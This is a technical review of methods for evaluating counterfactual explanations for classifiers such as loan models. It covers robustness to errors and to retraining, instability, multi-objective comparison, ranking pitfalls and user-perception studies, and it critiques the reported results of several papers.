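| Point | Fails, σ = 0.05 | Fails, σ = 0.1 | Smallest harmful error (l2) | Safe error in each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44% | 47% | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| B | 1.7% | 14% | 0.106 | 0.075 |
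| C | Almost never | 0.07% | 0.318 | 0.225 |

In tests on five datasets, errors of between a hundredth and a millionth of a standard deviation could invalidate the lowest-cost advice. In the Adult data, a hundredth of a standard deviation in age is 50 days and a millionth is about seven minutes. Advice for linear models was the most fragile, because the search gets closest to the true minimum for those models.

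They also prove that this fragility is unavoidable when larger changes always cost more and smaller ones are always allowed. If the advice left any room for error, the applicant could get the same outcome by doing slightly less, at a lower cost. The closest counterfactual lies at the boundary for the same reason.

The worst-case test is much stricter than the random one when there are many features. With 40 features and σ = 0.05, a typical random error has a length of 0.32, but in a linear model only about 0.05 of that is movement towards or away from the boundary, whereas a worst-case error of the same length moves the full 0.32 towards it. The random test better describes an applicant's ordinary slips, and the worst-case test suits a lender that has promised to approve anybody who comes within a stated distance.

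For neural networks, the search may miss the smallest harmful error. The error it finds is then only an upper limit on what the counterfactual can tolerate, and failing to find one does not prove that the advice is safe.

### Regions in which every point works

A lender can also give the applicant a range. *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization* (Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lender that will approve a loan at any salary between $50,000 and $54,200. The method finds the closest counterfactual that is valid for a list of errors, then looks for an error within the permitted range that makes it invalid. It adds this error to the list and repeats both steps until no such error remains. Because an exact solver performs both steps, the counterfactual is guaranteed to be valid across the whole region. This holds even for tree ensembles,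 where gradient-based methods don't work.

In the loan model, the centre of a region that allows an error of 0.05 in each feature must have a z of at least 1. Raising income by just over 0.20, about twice the minimum, achieves this. Any income above 0.45 combined with any savings above 0.35 then works.

Exact guarantees can take a long time to compute for tree ensembles. On the Diabetes data with permitted errors of 0.05, the method needed 0.15 seconds for a linear model, but for a random forest of 100 trees it reached the 1,000-second limit on 13 of 20 requests. With 100 boosted trees, it reached the limit on all 20. It can still return the best region it has found by then, which for the boosted trees allowed an average error of 0.022. The method treats categories as fixed.

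Maragno and colleagues compared their regions with the method of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues on small neural networks. At a required distance of 0.2 from the boundary, the older method met the requirement in 0% to 40% of cases, and the new one in 80% to 100%. Each figure comes from only ten people, so even a result of 100% is compatible with a true rate of 75%.

### Why tolerating errors does not mean surviving retraining

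In a linear model, an error in carrying out the advice changes z by Σw_j e_j, where e_j is the error in feature j. This change is the same wherever the counterfactual lies, so whether the counterfactual stays valid after a given error depends only on its z. Retraining changes the weights, which changes z by ΣΔw_j x′_j plus any change in the constant, where x′_j is the counterfactual's value for feature j. This effect grows with the feature values.

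C tolerates an error three times as large as B does, but the changed model 14u + 2v − 6.9 refuses C and accepts B. This is because the lower weight on savings lowers z by 7.6 at C, where savings are 0.95, and by only 3.6 at B, where they are 0.45.

Maragno and colleagues construct a general case. A model ignores the first feature and accepts when the second is at least 1, so a counterfactual with a second feature of 1.1 tolerates any error up to 0.1. Retraining then gives the first feature a small weight, and the new model accepts when x₂ − 0.05x₁ is at least 1. Somebody whose first feature is 4 now scores 0.9, and the model refuses them. (An arithmetic slip in the paper sets the first feature too low, at a value the new model would still accept. With these numbers, anything above 2 works.)

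A counterfactual can also remain valid after retraining but fail when the action taken differs slightly from the one recommended. Suppose the lender has a fixed rule that savings must exceed 0.40, and every retrained model learns it exactly. A counterfactual with savings of 0.401 stays valid after every retraining, but with σ = 0.05 the applicant misses the minimum 49% of the time. An evaluator therefore has to report the invalidation rate and validity after change separately.

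### How far the advice moves between similar people

The second test measures local instability, which Artelt and colleagues write as

average of d(CF(x), CF(x̃))

where CF(x) is the counterfactual for x, x̃ is the perturbed copy and d is a distance. Sometimes the model accepts the perturbed copy. For the loan applicant, this happens 8% of the time with σ = 0.05. Artelt and colleagues then search for a counterfactual in the opposite direction, back to the original class. A lender would give no advice in that case, so an evaluator should count these pairs separately.

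For a linear model with n features, the researchers prove that the average squared distance between the closest counterfactuals of two similar inputs is σ²(n − 1). They call this growth with n a "curse of dimensionality". But the average squared distance between the inputs themselves is σ²n, so the counterfactuals are slightly closer together than the inputs. The average squared difference between the two recommended changes is only σ², however many features there are. Two similar people may therefore have different counterfactuals but get almost the same advice about what to change. An evaluator should report both the distance between the counterfactuals and the distance between the recommended changes.

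Artelt and colleagues compared closest counterfactuals with plausible ones, which must lie in a dense region of the target class. They added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every feature. The table gives the median l1 distances for softmax regression, a linear classifier. The noise column lists the average l1 size of this noise, 0.80 times the number of features.

| Dataset | Noise | Closest | Plausible |
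|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 10.4 | 10.16 | 1.87 |
| Breast cancer | 23.9 | 24.04 | 22.48 |
| Handwritten digits | 51.1 | 53.71 | 48.78 |

The closest counterfactuals moved about as far as the inputs did, so they did not amplify the noise. Plausible counterfactuals moved less with all three classifiers tested, but the improvement was large only on the Wine data and was between 4% and 8% on the breast cancer data. A method can also have low instability because its counterfactuals barely depend on the person's input. If it gave everybody the same typical accepted case, its instability would be zero, but many people would have to change far more than necessary.

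### Running the search twice on the same person

Some of the measured instability may come from the search itself. In the loan model, raising income by 0.11 and raising savings by 0.11 are tied, so the search can return either, and the two targets are 0.22 apart. Artelt and colleagues prove that the closest counterfactuals for two inputs at most ε apart can differ by no more than 2ε plus twice the cost of the first input's counterfactual, so this gap is about as large as possible.

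If the search breaks the tie at random, two runs on the same applicant give different advice half of the time, with an average distance of 0.11. A test with perturbed inputs would give about the same distance, even though the perturbation did not cause it. The evaluator should therefore first run the search twice on the identical input and report that distance next to the one for perturbed inputs. Using a fixed rule for ties or offering both options removes this source of instability.

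### Dividing the movement by the cost

Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *CONFEX*, divide the distance between the two counterfactuals by the cost of the first:

sensitivity = average of ‖CF(x̃) − CF(x)‖ / ‖CF(x) − x‖

The new method, CONFEX-Tree, looks for counterfactuals only where nearby past cases support a confident prediction. The table gives the paper's results for a neural network on California housing data. MinDist is an exact search for the closest counterfactual, while ECCCo and Greedy are earlier methods that take uncertainty into account. The last column multiplies the average sensitivity by the average cost to give a rough estimate of the movement itself. The paper also reports the counterfactual stability score, which concerns errors around the counterfactual.

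| Method | l1 cost | Inliers | Sensitivity | Rough movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinDist | 0.02 | 69% | 4.18 | 0.08 |
| Wachter | 0.08 | 74% | 0.157 | 0.01 |
| ECCCo | 0.35 | 20% | 0.024 | 0.01 |
| Greedy | 1.71 | 1% | 0.013 | 0.02 |
| CONFEX-Tree | 0.21 | 86% | 0.026 | 0.01 |
| CONFEX-Tree, strictest setting | 1.39 | 0% | 0.000 | 0.00 |

Greedy is more than 300 times as stable as MinDist by sensitivity but only about four times as stable by estimated movement, so most of the difference in sensitivity comes from Greedy's very high cost. The strictest setting of CONFEX-Tree has perfect sensitivity, but all its counterfactuals are outliers. Bilkhoo and colleagues suspect that the method settles on isolated records at that setting. Low sensitivity is therefore desirable only if the cost and the fit to the data are also good.

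The size of the noise in these results is uncertain. The researchers draw perturbed inputs from a ball that fills 0.1% of the feature space, so that the same setting works for any number of features. If features range from 0 to 1, the ball's radius is 0.018 for two features, 0.35 for the eight in the housing data and 1.14 for 30. With 30 features, a perturbation meant to be small can therefore be longer than the full range of a feature.

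The housing results do not fit a radius of 0.35 either. If two inputs are about 0.3 apart and their counterfactuals each cost only 0.02, the counterfactuals must be at least 0.26 apart. That would give MinDist a sensitivity of about 13 instead of 4.18, so the noise was probably smaller. Stating the noise in the units of each feature would avoid the problem.

### Models that hide cheaper advice

Developers can also create instability deliberately. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) demonstrates an attack on four common search methods, including Wachter and DiCE. As *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) explains, these methods improve a candidate step by step and stop at the first local optimum, so the starting point determines which optimum they find. A dishonest developer can train a neural network so that the search finds advice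 of similar cost for two groups, but advice of much lower cost when a particular small change δ is added to the input. The developer can then add δ for the applicants it favours, and an auditor who compares the groups' costs without δ will find no bias.

Random noise is unlikely to reveal this because it will rarely resemble δ. The auditor should instead search, for each group, for the small perturbation that lowers the cost most.

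*Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* proves that the lowest possible costs for two people with the same decision cannot differ by more than the distance between them. Suppose two rejected applicants are 0.02 apart, and the search returns a change of 0.30 for one and 0.11 for the other. The first could reach the second's target at a cost of at most 0.13, so the search missed a lower-cost option. Provided both applicants may make the same changes, the search has failed in this way whenever their costs differ by more than the distance between them, and the other applicant's target is a better recommendation for the one with the higher cost.

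### When one counterfactual cannot be stable

Even an exact search can give similar people very different targets. *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* shows that it can be impossible to meet a Lipschitz condition, which requires the distance between two counterfactuals to be at most k times the distance between the two inputs, for some fixed k. Suppose a model refuses everyone inside a circle of radius 0.2 and accepts everyone outside it. Two applicants 0.001 apart, on opposite sides of the centre, have their closest counterfactuals in opposite directions, 0.4 apart. The ratio is 400, and it grows without limit as the applicants move closer together.

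A method that returns every counterfactual whose cost is within ε of the lowest satisfies a weaker condition. If two applicants are less than ε/2 apart, the first applicant's best target is also on the second's list. To see this, let d be the distance between them and m the second applicant's lowest cost. The first applicant could use the second's best target, so the first's lowest cost is at most m + d. From the second applicant's position, the first's best target then costs at most m + 2d, which is less than m + ε. Even these complete lists do not meet the full Lipschitz condition, because targets at the edge of the tolerance can drop off after a tiny step.

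To compare two lists of counterfactuals, the evaluator finds each counterfactual's nearest match in the other list. The average set distance takes the mean of these distances in each direction and then averages the two means. The maximum set distance uses the largest distance in each direction instead of the mean. If one loan applicant gets both the income target and the savings target, and another gets only the income target, the average set distance is 0.055 and the maximum is 0.11. The average can never exceed the maximum, but in the paper's l1 results for DiCE on an air-pollution dataset, the average is 0.87 and the maximum is 0.47. The 0.87 is probably a copying error, because the same figure appears there as DiCE's diversity.

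A complete list of counterfactuals is usually infinite, so the paper's practical method returns at most five. It takes nearby records that the model accepts, keeps those that lie in different directions from the applicant, and moves each one towards the applicant until it is close to the decision boundary. On the Diabetes dataset, the average l2 set distance after a small perturbation was 0.09, compared with 0.18 for DiCE. On a dataset of online news articles, it was 0.21, compared with 0.61 for DiCE.

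The final step of this method lowers the cost but leaves each target within 0.1 of a point that the model rejects, so a near miss is more likely to fail. Leaving the step out raised the average l2 cost from 0.52 to 0.64 on Diabetes and from 0.75 to 0.98 on the news data, while the set distances hardly changed. Leaving it out may still be the better choice for a lender whose applicants cannot hit their targets exactly.

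## Comparing methods on all the measures at once

The best counterfactual often depends on whether it is judged by cost, base validity, fit to the data or survival. A table of all four measures shows which choices remain. In the loan example, fit is the l1 distance to the nearest accepted applicant, assumed to be B for all three points.

| Point | l1 cost | Valid on the base model | Distance to nearest accepted applicant | Validity after change |
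|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | Yes | 0.14 | 25% |
| B | 0.25 | Yes | 0 | 100% |
| C | 0.55 | Yes | 0.70 | 75% |

B is better than C on three measures and equal on the fourth, so there is no reason to choose C over B on these measures alone. Choosing between A and B involves a trade-off, because A has less than half the cost of B but is valid under only one of the four changed models.

One option Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of options that no other option dominates, here A and B. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (Kinjo, 2025) applies this idea to a set of similarly accurate models. It treats each model's error at the counterfactual as one measure and returns a Pareto front for the user to choose from.

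Kinjo's claim that this approach ensures that no model's result gets worse is true only for a move to a point that dominates the starting point. If two models both start with an error of 0.4, a candidate with errors of 0.1 and 0.6 can be on the front even though the second model's error has risen. Being on the front is therefore a weak reason to choose a candidate. In the loan example, A is on the front and C is not, yet C survives three times as often as A.

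Dominance also depends on the list of measures. When cost is measured by maximum percentile shift, C has a slightly lower cost than B (0.49 compared with 0.50), so B no longer dominates it. C also changes fewer features and tolerates larger errors in carrying out the advice. A weak option is more likely to be best on at least one measure as the list grows, so an evaluator should fix the list before seeing the results.

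### An early comparison on three measures

Dutta and colleagues reported cost, survival and fit to the data side by side in 2022, when few papers on robustness did. They trained XGBoost tree ensembles on HELOC and German Credit and generated counterfactuals with four base methods. Feature Tweaking and FOCUS search for the lowest-cost counterfactual, while FACE and the nearest-record baseline return real records. They then applied RobX to each method's counterfactuals.

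They tested two sizes of model change. For minor changes, they either deleted one training record from German Credit or ten from HELOC and retrained, or changed one setting, such as the number or depth of the trees. Each minor change produced 20 new models. For moderate changes, they trained the base model on one half of the training data and the new models on the other half, also varying the number or depth of the trees.

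On German Credit, only 72.9% of the Feature Tweaking counterfactuals and 72.8% of those from FOCUS stayed valid after even the smallest change, the deletion of one record from about 700. For the other two methods, Dutta and colleagues give 84.4% for FACE and 92.5% for the nearest record in their introduction, but swap the two figures in their appendix. The appendix is probably right, because FACE counterfactuals also stayed valid more often than the nearest record in the same test with l2 cost (95.0% compared with 79.1%).

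The ranking of the methods depended on the type of change. On HELOC, FOCUS explanations survived more often than Feature Tweaking explanations after ten records were deleted (77.8% versus 71.1%), but less often after one setting was changed (37.1% versus 49.9%). The next table gives the results for HELOC under moderate changes, with l1 as the cost. The LOF labels are averages, and higher is better.

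| Base method | Cost | Validity after change | LOF label | Cost with RobX | Validity after change with RobX | LOF label with RobX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Tweaking | 0.19 | 18.7% | 0.40 | 1.55 | 100% | 0.92 |
| FOCUS | 0.21 | 29.5% | 0.36 | 1.52 | 100% | 0.91 |
| FACE | 2.86 | 89.4% | 0.68 | 2.30 | 100% | 0.78 |
| Nearest record | 0.96 | 35.1% | 0.81 | 1.61 | 100% | 0.93 |

RobX dominates FACE, since it improves all three measures. With the other base methods, it improves survival and fit but raises the cost. Dutta and colleagues write that the cost "increases only slightly" for these methods, but for Feature Tweaking it rises eightfold on HELOC, from 0.19 to 1.55, and almost seventeenfold on German Credit, from 0.13 to 2.17. Spread over HELOC's 20 features, 1.55 is an average change of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes the description easier to defend, but the total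 change is still eight times what the original advice required of an applicant.

Dutta and colleagues also tested their conservative counterfactuals, the real records that pass the stability test. These had a cost of 1.89, survived 100% of the time and had a label of 0.81, so Feature Tweaking with RobX dominates them. Six of the nine options on HELOC are on the Pareto front. The other three are FACE, FACE with RobX and the conservative counterfactuals. Feature Tweaking without RobX is on the front even though it fails more than 80% of the time.

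The tables omit coverage and standard deviations. Some rows also appear to contain copying errors. For example, two tables give different l2 costs for FOCUS with RobX on HELOC, 0.61 and 0.55, and the row with 0.55 is identical to the one for Feature Tweaking with RobX. Differences of a few hundredths between methods are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

### Why two measures are not enough

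Dutta and colleagues also compared RobX with a simple alternative, FOCUS with a raised cut-off. The results below are for HELOC, again with l1 cost and moderate changes.

| Method | Cost | Validity after change | LOF label | Inliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCUS, cut-off 0.5 | 0.21 | 29.5% | 0.36 | 68% |
| FOCUS, cut-off 0.7 | 0.59 | 92.2% | −0.01 | 49.5% |
| FOCUS, cut-off 0.75 | 1.13 | 98.9% | −0.32 | 34% |
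| FOCUS, cut-off 0.8 | 2.11 | 100% | −0.70 | 15% |
| FOCUS, cut-off 0.5, with RobX | 1.52 | 100% | 0.91 | 95.5% |

A cut-off of 0.8 matches RobX on survival, but 85% of its counterfactuals are outliers, so an applicant who followed one would end up unlike the people in the data. A cut-off of 0.75 has a cost a quarter lower than RobX's and survival only 1.1 points lower, but about two thirds of its counterfactuals are outliers.

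Leaving out either of the other measures is just as misleading. Without cost, RobX would appear to improve on every base method with no drawback. Feature Tweaking on German Credit would look excellent if survival were left out, with a cost of 0.13 and a label of 0.93, but 44% of its counterfactuals failed under moderate changes.

On HELOC, two options with nearly equal cost and survival differ in how well their counterfactuals fit the data. With l2 cost, FOCUS at a cut-off of 0.8 and FOCUS at 0.7 followed by RobX both had a cost of 0.60, and practically all their counterfactuals survived, but the share of inliers was 40% for the first and 85% for the second. With standardised features, their costs were 3.68 and 3.64 and all their counterfactuals survived, but the shares of inliers were 77.5% and 98.5%. The option with RobX therefore fits the data better under both scalings, although the size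 of its lead depends heavily on the scaling.

### Whether robust counterfactuals fit the data better

Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, found evidence that more realistic counterfactuals are also more robust. If this always held, an evaluator could measure one property and infer the other. They compared "sparse" counterfactuals, which are the closest ones, with "data-supported" counterfactuals, which must also lie where real data occur.

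They generated the sparse explanations with Growing Spheres and the exact solver of Ustun and colleagues. They generated the data-supported ones with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. Searching among the compressed versions tends to produce records like the real ones.

The researchers generated counterfactuals with one model and counted how many were still valid on other models with similar error rates. They tested linear models, random forests and transfers between the two, on the HELOC and Give Me Some Credit datasets. The data-supported counterfactuals transferred better in every case except from a random forest to linear models on HELOC, where they did slightly worse.

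For example, one rejected applicant had three payments that were 30 to 59 days late, four that were over 90 days late and none in between. The exact solver recommended one fewer payment that was 30 to 59 days late but two more that were 60 to 89 days late. This advice relies on a quirk of one model that another model may not share. Growing Spheres recommended −0.13 property loans, which is impossible. The autoencoder recommended no late payments, which most credit models would reward.

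The autoencoder's counterfactuals also require much larger changes. Pawelczyk and colleagues measured cost in percentiles and found that data-supported counterfactuals tended to cost more on both datasets. The true minimum cost of a data-supported counterfactual can never be lower than that of an unrestricted one, because the unrestricted search includes every data-supported candidate. For an idealised generative model, they derive an upper limit of twice the sparse cost, but they expect a larger gap in practice. In Dutta and colleagues' HELOC results, the nearest record cost 4.6 times as much as the FOCUS counterfactual.

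Later results do not support a general link. Hamman and colleagues applied T-Rex:I, their search method for raising a counterfactual's score, to the lowest-cost counterfactuals for neural networks on five datasets. They then retrained each network 50 times from new starting weights. The table shows the results before and after T-Rex:I, with cost measured by l1 distance.

| Dataset | Cost | Validity after change | LOF label |
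|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 0.40 → 1.02 | 38.8% → 98.2% | 0.49 → 0.38 |
| German Credit | 1.42 → 4.81 | 58.8% → 98.0% | 0.77 → 0.72 |
| CTG | 0.21 → 1.11 | 74.6% → 100% | 0.94 → 0.83 |
| Adult | 0.12 → 0.51 | 80.8% → 98.4% | 0.09 → 0.08 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 3.95 → 6.34 | 38.4% → 96.9% | −0.37 → 0.48 |

Survival rose on all five datasets. The share labelled as inliers fell on four of them, by at most 5.5 percentage points, and rose on Taiwanese Credit from 31.5% to 74%.

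That large improvement may be partly due to a poor starting point. With l2 cost on the same dataset, the counterfactuals meant to have the lowest cost averaged 2.84, while the nearest records averaged 2.18. The search therefore missed the minimum for many people, and most of its results were outliers. Moving such points further into the target class can easily bring them closer to real data.

Within a single dataset, a method can also do better on one measure and worse on another. On HELOC, the nearest records had a label of 0.80 but survived only 51.1% of the time, while T-Rex:I had a label of 0.38 and survived 98.2% of the time. Across the six methods in that test, the rank correlation between label and survival is −0.71, but with so few methods, a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance.

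*Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* reports that its own method produced the most plausible counterfactuals on all three datasets and had the best robustness score on two of them. On the third, Breast Cancer, another method scored better on robustness, but its counterfactuals were less plausible and only 79.2% of them were valid, compared with 97.2% for the paper's method.

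The link between robustness and fit to the data seems to depend on how a method gains its robustness. RobX moves counterfactuals towards stable real records, which usually improves both survival and fit. Raising the cut-off or following the gradient of a score pushes them further into the target class, whether or not there are data there. Being a real record is also not enough to make a counterfactual robust. In the benchmark by Kostrzewa and Zięba, the nearest records were 12 to 18 points less robust than the robust methods' counterfactuals on three of four datasets, at a similar distance.

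### Comparing at the same cost

Most robust methods have a setting that trades cost against survival, so a single result for each method mostly reflects the value its developers chose. It is fairer to run each method at several values and plot survival against cost. The setting is the cut-off in FOCUS, the stability threshold in RobX, and the risk parameter in the ensemble method of Noorani and colleagues.

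Giving two methods the same setting does not make them comparable, even when both settings look like probabilities. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* lets the user choose the minimum average probability that an ensemble of models must give the target class. The paper also describes this setting as the share of models that predict that class, which is a different quantity. If two models give probabilities of 0.95 and 0.45, the average is 0.70, but with a cutoff of 0.5 only one model predicts the target class. If both give 0.70, the average is the same and both predict it. The setting is still convenient for tracing a curve, because changing it requires no retraining.

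The evaluator then reads off each method's survival and fit at the same cost. If no setting gives exactly that cost, the evaluator can estimate both values by drawing a straight line between the two nearest settings. On HELOC, the nearest record costs 0.96. FOCUS costs 0.59 at a cut-off of 0.7 and 1.13 at 0.75, so 0.96 is 69% of the way between them. Its survival is 92.2% at the lower cut-off and 98.9% at the higher one, which gives an estimate of 96.8% at a cost of 0.96. A lender could achieve this average by using the higher cut-off for a random 69% of applicants and the lower one for the rest, provided both settings return a counterfactual for everyone.

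| Dataset and l1 cost | Method | Validity after change | Inliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC, 0.96 | Nearest record | 35.1% | 90.5% |
| HELOC, 0.96 | FOCUS, higher cut-off | 96.8% | 39% |
| HELOC, 1.52 | FOCUS with RobX | 100% | 95.5% |
| HELOC, 1.52 | FOCUS, higher cut-off | 99.3% | 26% |
| German Credit, 0.76 | Nearest record | 65.9% | 100% |
| German Credit, 0.76 | FOCUS, higher cut-off | 84.1% | 93% |

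On HELOC, RobX is better on both remaining measures at a cost of 1.52. At a cost of 0.96, a higher cut-off gains 62 points of survival over the nearest record but loses 52 points of fit. On German Credit, the higher cut-off gains 18 points of survival and loses only 7 of fit, which many lenders would accept. An average over the two datasets would describe neither, so the evaluator should report results separately for each dataset, and also for each type of model. Furman and colleagues average over linear models and neural networks, which could hide the fact that a method works well on only one of them.

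A curve covers only the range of costs tested. If one method was run only at costs up to 1 and another only at costs above 2, the evaluator has to run the methods at more settings before comparing them.

The last step is to check whether a difference would recur with another base model. Suppose that at equal cost, one method's survival exceeds another's by 6, 4, 7, −1 and 5 points on five base models. The average difference is 4.2 points, with a standard error of 1.4 and a 95% interval from 0.3 to 8.1. The first method is probably better, but its lead could be negligible. Dutta and colleagues and Hamman and colleagues each describe only one base model per dataset, so their results are not enough for this check.

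Strict dominance gives too much weight to tiny differences. In the l1 results of Hamman and colleagues, T-Rex:I dominates Stable Neighbor Search, the method from *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, on three of five datasets. On the other two, T-Rex:I has a lower cost and a better label, but its survival is 0.2 and 0.3 points lower, which is less than the variation between retrained models. An evaluator can decide in advance to count differences below, say, one point as ties.

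Naming the important comparisons in advance also helps. Eight methods form 28 pairs, and testing each pair on three measures takes 84 tests. If no method were better than any other, about four of those tests would still be significant at the 5% level. Comparing each robust method only with the two baselines avoids most of these false positives.

### How a single score can reverse a ranking

Readers often want a single best method, which is usually chosen by average rank or a weighted sum. Both can change the order of two methods for reasons unrelated to either method.

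In the HELOC results above, FOCUS at a cut-off of 0.7 does better than the nearest record on cost and survival. When only these two methods are compared, FOCUS ranks 1, 1 and 2 on the three measures, an average of 1.33, and the nearest record comes second with an average of 1.67. The next table shows the result of adding the two lowest-cost methods to the comparison.

| Method | Rank by cost | Rank by survival | Rank by fit | Average rank |
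|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest record | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2.33 |
| Feature Tweaking | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2.33 |
| FOCUS, cut-off 0.7 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2.67 |
| FOCUS, cut-off 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.67 |

The nearest record is now ahead of FOCUS at 0.7, although neither method's results have changed. The two added methods rank between them only on fit, which moves FOCUS down two places on that measure. Feature Tweaking shares first place even though more than 80% of its counterfactuals fail. Ranks don't reflect the size of each difference, so a lead of 0.02 in cost counts as much as a lead of 57 points in survival.

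A weighted sum keeps the sizes of the differences between methods, but it depends on the units. Suppose the score is the share of counterfactuals that survive plus the share that are inliers, minus the l1 cost. FOCUS at a cut-off of 0.7 scores 0.922 + 0.495 − 0.59, or 0.83, and FOCUS with RobX scores 1 + 0.955 − 1.52, or 0.44. If the cost is instead averaged over the 20 features, as in some papers, the scores become 1.39 and 1.88, so FOCUS with RobX scores higher even though neither method's advice to any applicant has changed.

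Kinjo gives another reason to avoid weighted sums when the measures are the errors of several models. At the minimum of such a sum, a small change that lowers one model's error typically raises another's, so the weights determine which model's result gets worse.

If a decision requires weights, the evaluator can publish the weight at which the order changes. In the example, RobX's combined score for survival and fit is 0.538 higher, and its l1 cost is 0.93 higher. RobX ranks higher if a unit of l1 cost counts for less than 0.58 of a full point on the other two measures, and readers can judge whether it should.

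### A template for the results

The heading of a results table should state the dataset, the features that may change, the scaling, the number of base models and factuals, the time limit and the change families. It should also give the LOF settings and the share of accepted test records that count as inliers (93% in the example below). Each robust method appears at two or more settings.

The numbers are invented to illustrate how to read such a table. The strict setting has the highest validity after change, but the moderate setting has higher end-to-end robustness because it returns a counterfactual for more people. The strict setting has no finite 90th percentile of cost because 12% of requests failed and count as infinitely costly. The moderate setting and the nearest record have similar median costs. Neither dominates the other, because the moderate setting's counterfactuals survive more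 often but the nearest record fits the data better. The figures after ± are standard deviations across base models.

| Measure | Lowest cost | Nearest record | Robust method, moderate | Robust method, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 100% | 98% | 88% |
| Base validity | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Median l1 cost, all requests | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 90th percentile of l1 cost, all requests | 0.45 | 1.10 | 1.20 | None |
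| Inliers | 70% | 92% | 85% | 88% |
| Median distance to nearest accepted record | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Validity after change, average of families | 50% ± 6 | 82% ± 5 | 93% ± 3 | 98% ± 1 |
| Validity after change, worst family | 35% | 75% | 88% | 96% |
| Accepted by every changed model | 10% | 55% | 70% | 90% |
| End-to-end robustness | 50% | 82% | 91% | 86% |
| Invalidation rate for stated errors | 45% | 15% | 8% | 3% |
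| Local instability, l1 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

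## Checking the measures against people's judgements

A counterfactual with a low cost and a good fit to the data is supposed to be easier to understand and carry out. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* tested this by comparing computed scores with ratings from 167 people recruited online. They rated 85 counterfactuals: 30 for a model that sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous, 30 for one that predicts obesity levels and 25 for one that predicts heart disease. Each person rated 12, so each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings.

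Participants answered five questions on a four-point scale about whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The answers were strongly correlated, so the researchers also averaged them into one quality score. They compared the ratings with seven computed measures.

| Measure | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Sparsity | Number of changed features |
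| Proximity | l1 distance from the factual |
| Closeness | Average l1 distance to the five nearest training records |
| Diversity | How independent the changed features are of one another |
| Oracle score | Base model's probability for the target class times a second model's |
| Trust score | Distance to the nearest other class divided by distance to the predicted class |
| Completeness | How much of the weight of the five most important features the changes cover |

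Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with the quality score. Its correlation was 0.31, which accounts for about 9% of the variation, and the correlations for the other six measures were all within 0.1 of zero. The results differed between datasets. On the mushroom data, sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity had correlations of −0.38 to −0.64 with some of the ratings. On the obesity data, diversity, trust score and completeness had correlations of 0.37 to 0.52. On the heart disease data, no correlation was significant.

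The signs of the correlations are hard to interpret because 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no". The researchers conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes on the mushroom data, which is correct only if they reversed the scale before computing the correlations. They don't mention doing so, and their average ratings seem to use the original scale. Understandability has the lowest average, 1.87, which would make it the worst-rated quality on a reversed scale. If the correlations also use the original scale, people preferred more and larger changes. Either way, the correlations are mostly weak and vary between datasets.

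Combining the measures did not help much. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with five types of prediction model and scored them by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average rating, and negative for anything worse. Random forests did best, with an average R² of −0.47, and linear regression averaged −1.25. In the paper's detailed example (satisfaction on the heart disease data), the highest R² was 0.33, with three measures. Some of that is probably luck, because it was the best of 127 attempts on 25 explanations.

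With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only large effects: a correlation of at least 0.5, or an R² of at least 0.40. On the heart disease data, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.4 and 0.4. All the counterfactuals came from one method, CEGP, and reached the target class. Their quality scores varied by only about 0.22 points around an average of 2.10, which left little variation to predict. The study is good evidence that none of these measures can replace ratings across different datasets, but a moderate correlation between the measures and the ratings remains possible.

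### Whether people would act on closer advice

None of the five questions covered how hard the changes would be or whether the participant would make them. In *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024) recruited 362 Japanese workers who were interested in a car loan and had them submit their own profiles. Two weeks later, each participant received a rejection with five recommendations and rated each one on a seven-point scale for whether it was a reasonable explanation and whether they would carry it out.

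Neither l1 distance nor the number of changed features was related to whether people found the explanation reasonable. People were most willing to act on the smallest changes, and their willingness fell as the distance grew, then levelled off. A method that slightly shortens very long distances may therefore improve its average cost without making anyone more willing to act. The researchers recommend a firm upper limit on the distance.

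The result on reasonableness may not apply to real models. A hidden rule about income caused every rejection, but the profiles left income out, so all the recommendations concerned other features. One participant, told to telework for two to four hours a day instead of up to two, gave the explanation the lowest rating, which is sensible because the advice had nothing to do with the decision.

In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) had people choose between options instead of rating them. In a pilot, 20 crowd-workers each saw 20 rejected loan applications, with two ways to get each one approved. One option had the lower plain l1 distance, and the other had the lower distance when weighted by the researchers' own estimates of how hard each feature is to change. Participants chose the option with the lower plain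 distance about 64% of the time, so the estimated weights predicted their choices worse than chance. Participants also disagreed with one another about which changes were hardest.

### Giving each person their own weights

The main study recruited 41 people, largely through student mailing lists and personal contacts. In a first interview, each person chose between two options in 25 scenarios, and the study estimated that person's weights from these choices. A second interview used 15 new scenarios, in which one option had the lower plain distance and the other had the lower distance under that person's weights. Participants chose the option with the lower weighted distance 80.2% of the time, and 39 of the 41 did so in most of their scenarios.

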